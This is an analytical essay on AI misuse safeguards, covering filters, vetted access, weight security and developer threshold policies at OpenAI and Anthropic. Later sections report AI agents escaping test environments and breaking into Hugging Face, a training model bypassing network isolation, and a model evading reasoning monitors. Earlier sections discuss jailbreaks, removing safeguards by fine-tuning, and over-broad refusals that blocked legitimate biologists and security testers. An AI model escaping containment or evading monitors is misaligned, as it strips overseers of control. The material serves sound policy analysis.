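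The stricter filter stops two more dangerous requests every five days, but it also blocks 90,000 more harmless ones every day. The narrower filter covers fewer topics, so it lets through one dangerous request every two days that the original filter would have stopped, but it removes 90% of the false alarms. This is why developers first built narrow filters. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe covers only CBRN weapons, and its refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 5,000 refusals a day at this scale.

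The false alarms also fall mostly on people who ask about biology. Suppose professional biologists send 50,000 of the 10 million requests and receive 8,000 of the 10,000 wrongful blocks. The filter then wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 overall, but about one in six of the biologists' requests. The last row of the table shows the results if the developer exempts those biologists after checking who they are, assuming that none of the dangerous requests comes from a vetted user. If one of the ten dangerous requests did, the filter would stop about 8.6 of them instead of 9.5.

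Narrow filters work best against novices who want known weapons, because few legitimate users need the same answers. Anthropic decided they might no longer be enough for Fable 5, because it was also worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. Much of what such attackers would ask is everyday work for honest scientists, so Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at first, along with much security work. It reported that its filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, but the filters were clearly much broader. A developer that uses such broad filters has to identify the professionals it wants to serve.

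### Who gets vetted access

OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI then added higher tiers for people who could show they were defenders. The expanded programme was meant for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog, and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists Bank of America, BlackRock and Cisco among the members. The article adds that OpenAI may restrict some abilities for customers whose use it cannot see.

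Approved customers could later use GPT-5.5 for defensive work, but OpenAI does not let them pass this access on to their own customers. In its Japanese application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI asks for extra proof of identity and a professional reason, and acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse. OpenAI is more selective with GPT-6 Cyber, which only a few vetted customers have.

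In biology, OpenAI vets organisations, which can apply to use its general models for legitimate research through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants answer questions about their organisation and its plans. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences, has its own access programme. To use it, an organisation must work to improve human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) states that eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to use the model since 11 September 2026. Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build tools against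 pandemics.

The stricter rule for biology makes sense because an institution has biosafety procedures and a security policy that OpenAI can ask about, while an individual can show little more than an identity document and a degree.

Anthropic gives vetted users Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of the public Claude Fable. The first users of Mythos 5 were organisations that defend important software, and Anthropic removed only the cyber safeguards for them. It planned to give biologists a version that would help with biology and chemistry but not with hacking. This separation limits the damage from a vetting mistake, because a dishonest biologist who passes the checks still can't use the model to break into networks.

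Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three levels, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic says organisations that use its API or enterprise product can apply for any of them, while people on ordinary subscriptions are eligible for Defense Access. Approved users must still follow the usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access.

Vetting also makes deterrence more effective, because a developer can trace a user much more easily when it has their name and employer on file. But checks on identity and employment are poor at finding a trusted professional with a hidden motive. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so he would probably have passed any check in these programmes.

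### The cost to biologists and security researchers

Filtering has hurt biologists the most. When Fable 5 came out, it sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, even questions about symptoms or laboratory results. An update on 7 August reduced these diversions by about 85%, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model isn't yet usable for professional research because it still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. These topics are hard to avoid in medicine. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

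Anthropic's own claims suggest the loss is considerable. It says Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its protein specialists. Anthropic limited most outside biologists to its weaker Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in an access programme. If the tenfold figure is roughly right for other laboratories, the restrictions delay some treatments. Nobody has estimated how many, so it is hard to compare these delays with the risk of an attack.

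Security researchers say the restrictions can make everyone less safe, because defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. Fable 5 blocked testers whom clients had hired to break into their networks. Anthropic said the model would keep blocking them until the company could limit such help to "known good actors". The classifier Anthropic built after the Amazon report also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder.

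Anthropic says its filters for Fable 5.1 make 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. This is partly because a policy change now lets the model look for software flaws, though it still may not write code to exploit them. This limit is reasonable because a defender can fix a flaw without a finished attack.

Anthropic defends the broad filters by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, and Anthropic did loosen the filters within two months. It is less persuasive for the virologists and toxicologists who still could not use the model for their work.

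Access is also unequal among professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for life scientists was still invite-only in September. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical researchers to apply. Nationality has also mattered, as a set of American organisations got Mythos 5 back first after the June shutdown, with the US government's approval.

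The newsletter AppSec Santa reports that Claude's safeguards blocked a security researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. It suggests that public work tied to a known organisation may help an applicant. This is only one person's experience, but published work and a recognised employer are easy to check, so vetting will tend to favour established people over students, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries.

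Some critics object to any concentration of this kind. One critic of Anthropic's limits on help with AI research called concentrating such capabilities "net negative for humanity" (Fortune, 2026). The objection is stronger if the restrictions last for years, because vetted companies could build a lead over everyone else. Opening the models to everyone would remove the inequality but would also give a graduate with a grudge the same help as a virologist. Cheaper and faster checks, with a way to appeal, would address much of the unfairness at less risk.

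### Attackers who split their requests

A patient attacker could divide a project into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts or companies. The platform behind the chikungunya application already spread its requests over more than one company by passing some to a competitor's model.

One reply is that splitting a project into separate requests takes knowledge. The attacker has to know which pieces are needed, judge whether each answer is right and combine the results. Novices lack this knowledge, so splitting mainly helps people who need the model less. This argument will weaken as poorly protected models become better at planning.

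Splitting a project into many requests also gives the developer more chances to notice it. If a project takes 40 requests and each has an independent 5% chance of setting off a filter, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. But a single real alarm is hard to pick out among 10,000 false ones a day, so the developer has to connect it with the attacker's other requests. A company can do this using its own stored conversations, although 30 days of records may be too short for a project that lasts months.

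Vetted access makes it harder for an attacker to use multiple accounts. If only identified users can get the most dangerous help, each new account with that access requires another person who can pass the checks. The attacker can still open ordinary accounts, but these give access only to filtered models or to weaker ones, like those that gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help.

Companies have no comparably good defense against attackers who spread a project across several of them, because each company sees only its own part. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and the severity scale should help companies discuss new techniques, but neither measure gives anyone a combined view of what one person has asked several models. Companies could build that view by sharing records of suspicious users, but the filters produce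 so many false alarms that the records would include innocent scientists too. Until something like it exists, much depends on the least careful company with a capable model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home avoids these checks altogether.

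## Protecting model weights, and what open release changes

To run a model on their own hardware, an attacker needs either an open-weight model or a stolen copy of a closed one. The developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. The model's training to refuse harmful requests does, but anyone who has the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples.

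Misusing a model is also far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) to run a model. At that price, a thief could generate a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for under $5.

The threshold comes with a security requirement because a developer can block a new jailbreak for every user but cannot recall stolen weights. If a company only had to filter its public product, anyone who broke into its network and copied the model could use it without the filters to get help with an attack. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

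### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to stop each group. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers | Independent layers of security |
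|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who try every target at once | Not specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making little effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
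| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, on their few most important targets | 8 |

The main controls restrict where the weights are and who can reach them. The developer encrypts all copies and keeps them in a few central, monitored systems. From SL3, staff work with the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. The developer also checks its suppliers and hires outside experts to try to steal the weights. At SL4, it builds the most critical protections into hardware, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the system, because it no longer trusts ordinary software for them.

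Such a cap works because the weights are far larger than the model's answers. Copying two terabytes of weights over a connection that carries one megabyte per second takes about 23 days, but the same connection could deliver more than 150 answers of a thousand words every second. Some of RAND's experts thought caps like this were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, but others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper that work.

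Each added layer helps because an attacker has to get through all of them. If the layers are independent and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each one, two layers reduce the overall chance to 1% and four reduce it to 0.01%. The layers may not be independent, however, because a system administrator's stolen account might open several at once.

The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements, which companies can work towards, but its publication doesn't show that anyone has met them.

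Even if a company's weights are perfectly protected, a rival who learns how it trains its models could use those methods to build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. But stolen weights are much more useful to a small group of attackers than stolen methods, because training a model still takes a great deal of computing power.

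### Where Anthropic's standard falls

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is close to SL3. The May 2025 version is meant to protect against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets rather than Anthropic in particular. It excludes states that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown flaws.

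The standard requires access controls, checks on software and hardware suppliers, monitoring, traps for intruders and independent audits. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on meeting it. If the company could not protect a model well enough, even with temporary measures, that version of the policy required it to delete the weights.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected its tests to confirm that a model needing only ASL-3 would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes sense for a government that already employs weapons scientists and would use the model itself. The reasoning is weaker if the government's hackers sell the weights or lose control of them, because people who do need the help could then get it.

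For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4. It promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3, across a wider range of uses. The difference has no immediate effect for weapons, since Anthropic judges that its models are below CB-2. But it also recommends SL4 for automated research, a threshold it declared met in its prospectus filing. For that threshold, it plans ambitious security research projects but does not promise to reach SL4 by itself.

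### The insider exclusion

Since May 2025, ASL-3 has not required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is based on access, not skill. The exclusion therefore covers the people who could most easily take the weights.

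RAND's SL3 includes disgruntled employees among the attackers to defend against, and METR's template requires protection against insiders once a model reaches the chemical and biological threshold. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. A company that gives up on insider controls is also less likely to stop some outsiders, because a criminal who takes over an engineer's laptop appears on the system as the engineer.

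The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. In a hypothetical company where 500 employees have access, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights, the chance of theft is about 5% a year. With 30 such employees, it falls to 0.3%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that companies must reduce access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable, because researchers need the weights to do their jobs.

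Anthropic's exclusion reflects a real difficulty, and the company said it would keep improving these protections as it prepared for higher levels. It now plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff. Still, the exclusion fits badly with a threshold about non-state attackers, because an employee who steals the weights alone is a non-state attacker. The employee would not need to want mass casualties either, since publishing the weights for money or on principle would give everybody access to them.

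### Models that anyone can download

Open release gives every user the model weights that a thief would otherwise have to steal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models broaden access to powerful tools and support research, but that developers cannot recall them and users can bypass their built-in safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic conceded that a model with public weights might never pass the required misuse tests, because fine-tuning would probably remove its safeguards easily.

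RAND's recent tests support that view. Guerra's team evaluated several open-weight models and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models. She told RAND that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She gave no scores in the interview, so it is hard to tell how close the models are. She stressed that tampering is possible with closed models too.

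Attackers may not have to remove a model's guardrails themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of model versions with their guardrails deliberately removed are already available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A novice who can't fine-tune a model can download one of these instead.

Refusal rates are a poor measure of an open model's danger because users can alter a copy so that it no longer refuses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models, open and closed, on biology questions. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Better refusals would discourage a casual user of an open model but would do little against someone who used an altered copy.

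A developer can instead estimate what the model could do in the worst case. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyber, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag exercises.

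Even then, gpt-oss did not outperform OpenAI's closed model o3 or substantially advance what existing open models could do, according to the summary in Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The comparison with o3 tests whether the model is dangerous in itself, while the comparison with existing open models tests marginal risk.

The first result is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. The second compares the release only with open models already available, so the baseline shifts as new ones come out.

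The method is clearly better than testing only the model as released. Wallace and colleagues had the skills and computing power of a leading AI company, which few attackers have. But they could use only the techniques available in 2025, while anyone with a copy of the weights can keep applying newer ones. A developer considering an open release therefore needs a larger safety margin than one that can withdraw its model.

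Few developers appear to be this careful. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways of testing that account for the particular risks of open models. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

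Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal information it has learned, while data filtering aims to keep it from learning that information. For instance, the developer removes documents about dangerous biology before training begins, so that an attacker has no suppressed knowledge to recover and must teach the model the subject from scratch.

Researchers usually measure resistance to tampering by how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives before the dangerous ability returns. In each step, the attacker shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Refusal training fails within a few steps, according to the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, while a method that trains models to resist tampering survives hundreds.

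Filtering the training data works much better. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on filtered data. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

But *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a model of that size probably cost only about $200. The largest frontier models have trillions of parameters. If the cost per step rises in proportion to size, the same number of steps on a one-trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000. That would deter a casual attacker, but not a cult with Aum Shinrikyo's budget. Nobody has rigorously studied whether larger models would need more steps or fewer, so the true figure could be very different.

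Agents also weaken the protection from data filtering because they can look up the missing information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out, or approximate restricted biological tools using published literature and open-source software.

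Filtering also affects legitimate users, since a model trained without virology texts is less useful to a vaccine laboratory. If the model is open, the developer has no unfiltered version to offer vetted researchers unless it keeps one closed. Filtering is therefore most attractive for narrow material that few legitimate users need. It can slow down a novice who lacks the sources, the kind of attacker CB-1 covers, more than an expert who already has them.

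### What a lead of a few months is worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a post on the personal blog The Counterfactual, gives an average of roughly three months. These are general comparisons, so a particular open model could be much further behind or much closer in biology.

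If open models catch up with closed ones within months, it is reasonable to ask whether strict safeguards on closed models achieve anything. One answer is that the threshold no longer matters, at least for known weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached it. With a lag of four to seven months, open models of similar general ability were available by the end of that year, and a graduate whom Claude refuses today could download one.

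The developers of those models may also have made no promises about thresholds. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* says the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western companies increasingly keep their frontier models closed. On this view, Western safeguards mostly inconvenience legitimate researchers, while attackers switch to other models.

The other answer is that even a short delay has value. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard that stopped 90% of newly able attackers prevented about 1.7 attacks a year. If an open model removes that benefit after four months, the safeguard prevents about 0.6 attacks in total. That is far fewer, but still a large benefit when a single attack could kill thousands of people.

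The benefit also recurs with each new model. If the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate the institute estimated in February, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. As long as the lead lasts and the closed models' safeguards hold, attackers who rely on open models will have weaker help than frontier models could give.

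The case for buying time is much stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones. In four months, many organisations can repair known software flaws if they get access to the stronger model first, but that is too short to develop and distribute vaccines against unknown diseases, or to pass a law on DNA orders and equip every supplier to follow it.

Tests of closed models also give governments advance warning about open ones. If tests show that a closed model can replace a leading weapons specialist, an open model may be able to do the same within months. Governments could use that time to prepare, or to press developers not to publish such a model's weights. The threshold would then matter for future models even if it came too late for known weapons.

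Restricting open release would also have drawbacks. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models help outside researchers study AI safety by letting them inspect the weights and fine-tune the models freely, and that they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The post weighs these benefits against the danger of weapons, and says the harms of open release become more extreme at somewhat higher capability levels.

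So the threshold on closed models protects most against abilities that open models do not yet have, and protects less as open models gain them. Much of the remaining protection against known weapons has to come from outside the AI companies.

### RAND's nine measures

On 18 August 2026, RAND (2026) announced a nine-measure plan for preventing a large biological attack that uses AI. The plan assumes that each measure will sometimes fail.

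| Approach | Number of measures | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and tools | 3 | Include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Expands the screening of products and customers for biological precursors |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitor the use of AI models in real time, and share warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |
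| Deter attacks | 3 | Provide early warning, identify the attacker and respond quickly to an outbreak |

The measures suit different attackers. A lone individual may give up if they can't get the materials or information. A well-funded group can often get around such barriers, so RAND puts more weight on convincing the group that an attack would fail or that investigators would trace it.

The first group of measures still depends partly on AI companies, but it also covers biological data. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Guerra proposes tiers of access that would let legitimate scientists use the datasets an attacker would value most. Researchers already handle human genome data in a similar way to protect privacy. Axios notes that this could slow down science, since biologists are used to sharing data freely.

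DNA screening works against users of both open and closed models, because neither can supply physical material. The seller checks whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. In the 2025 forecasting survey, experts thought that private weights, strong protection against jailbreaks and DNA screening would together remove most of the added risk. If the weights are public, screening is the only one of the three that still works.

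Harvard's Belfer Center calls screening a major weakness in controlling access, because US rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't apply to every provider. An attacker could look for a provider that doesn't screen, or split an order among several providers.

A fixed list of known dangerous sequences may also become outdated. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that such lists would not be enough if people could easily design new organisms, although it considered that ability well beyond the best AI systems at the time. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends another approach, which is to examine how a customer arrived at a design by screening metadata and audit logs before anyone makes the DNA.

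The detection measures are meant to catch attackers who spread their work across several providers. Someone might question several models, order DNA from two companies and buy equipment from a third. Each step can look harmless, but together they may form a recognisable pattern. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that detecting this pattern requires a central system for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide. Someone who runs an open model at home leaves no records with an AI company, so the system would have to rely on purchases and other traces.

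Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, can deter a government or a group that wants to survive, but it does little to deter someone who expects to die. It can also be hard to prove who was responsible, as the anthrax letters showed. Fast outbreak response saves lives whoever released the pathogen and whatever model they used.

Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. RAND wants governments to start now because some measures will take years to build and test, far longer than open models have recently needed to catch up. It also warns that several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. For example, an American screening law would not stop a buyer from ordering DNA in a country without one.

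## What crossing the threshold obliges a developer to do

Measures outside AI companies will take years to build, so for now most of the protection depends on what a developer does when its model crosses a threshold. A framework can require the developer to have safeguards in place before release, to have them in place during development, or to stop development. If it requires safeguards only before release, the company can still train and use a dangerous model internally, where an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or the model could act without permission.

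OpenAI attaches a different mix of duties to each of its two levels. The table covers biology, chemistry and cyber.

| Duty | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Required | Required |
| Safeguards during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cyber | Required, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model |
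| Stop | None | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

The last cell requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has "specified" what adequate protection would be. It can do that by writing down a standard, which may take weeks, while building the protections may take much longer. Once the standard exists, OpenAI no longer has to stop, but it must have adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI had not worked out the standard when it wrote the clause in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

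OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against malicious users are good enough by showing that these users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The case for releasing GPT-6 Cyber depends heavily on the argument about trustworthy access. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may give opinions but have no veto.

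### The GPT-6 Astra case

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. If a model is classified as Critical, the framework requires a "halt" rather than a slowdown.

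Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI slowed down partly because of Astra, but also because other OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

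Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. If the monitoring system raised an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them.

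The company restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cyber, its first model at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities, and defenders were to get wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

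### How OpenAI squared the release with the halt clause

*Path to Astra*, the announcement of 1 September, doesn't mention the halt clause. The closest it comes is a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own.

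If those requirements count as a Critical standard, OpenAI had specified one by the day it classified Astra, so the duty to halt had already ended. Before that day OpenAI had only a suspicion, so it could say the duty had not yet begun. On this reading, OpenAI could continue development throughout without breaking the clause.

The wording allows that reading, but it would make the clause very weak, because a company could delay its formal finding until it had written the standard and so never have to halt development. The published requirements are also general aims, with no criteria for judging whether they have been met. OpenAI had been stricter about biology in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. If it had treated Astra as Critical from 7 August on the same basis, it would have had to halt development or publish a standard that day.

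Astra's safeguards were an improvement. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring would have to stop the other 8.5%. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. Those monitors mainly guard against a model acting without permission, so the finding weakens OpenAI's case on that risk more than its case on malicious users.

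### OpenAI's position since the release

OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to scrutiny of several companies whose models had escaped from tests. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggested what the new framework might include. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which is an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify it.

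Requiring safety cases would change when the duty begins. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI first assesses whether a model is capable enough to need special safeguards. With safety cases, it would need a safety argument for every frontier training run, even if the model turns out to fall below the threshold.

In another failure, on 20 September, a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar".

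OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out its current practice. The company relies on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protections against misuse and misalignment after release. IT之家 adds that frontier training environments no longer have live internet access, and that Control Room can stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI was still using the old levels earlier that month, when it applied Critical to GPT-6 Cyber.

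The longest pauses at OpenAI followed escapes from its test environments. The Critical finding contributed to the August slowdown, but no capability finding by itself led to a complete stop. The duty to have safeguards in place before release has mattered most in practice against malicious users of the public product.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies included a pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and separated the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry.

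In its announcement of the change, which does not mention the pledge, Anthropic says it had hoped its thresholds would force its own staff to build safeguards, encourage other developers to adopt similar policies, and provide evidence that would persuade governments to act. It expected the safeguards for the most capable models to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped governments would be helping by the time they were needed.

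Anthropic says the first two hopes largely came true. It built its classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The third hope did not come true, because test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections the old policy envisaged were also beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic gives the example of RAND's SL5, which RAND thought would probably need help from national security agencies.

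Anthropic thought that defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily would defeat their purpose. The revised policy also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Each company may therefore keep going even if all of them would prefer a joint pause.

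Anthropic replaced some firm commitments with public goals and says it will grade itself on them openly. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, to have outside experts review it. In the reports, it must discuss any gap between its own protections and its recommendations for the industry.

OpenAI has since said in a policy statement that it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

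### Whether a movable line binds anyone

Critics argue that voluntary thresholds do not bind developers, who can amend their policies if compliance becomes too expensive. The developer also defines the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Stopping would do little commercial harm while models are far below the threshold but a great deal once a competitor is about to release something better, so the developer is most likely to change its promise when that promise would matter most.

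The record partly supports them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after finding that its models had approached some thresholds. Three months later it reworded its threshold for novel weapons, probably raising it. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its separate threshold for AI research, but it had not committed to the security it recommends at that threshold. OpenAI did slow down, but there is no visible sign that its halt clause was the reason.

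But companies have acted on their promises. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and accepted the burden of much heavier monitoring. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required it to build filters that customers disliked and that cost money to run. Employees can appeal to a published commitment, and outsiders can use it to notice when a company changes course. People can criticize *Path to Astra*, for example, because they can compare it with the 2025 clause.

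Anthropic also says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is more honest than keeping a pledge it expected to break. This answers the charge of bad faith, but not the complaint that nobody outside the company can hold it to the next version. Which company is more cautious can also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that in August, OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious company in public, said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

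### When rivals release something similar

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if another company has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use the other model.

OpenAI's clause applies if the company can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An open-weight release at the High level could easily trigger the clause.

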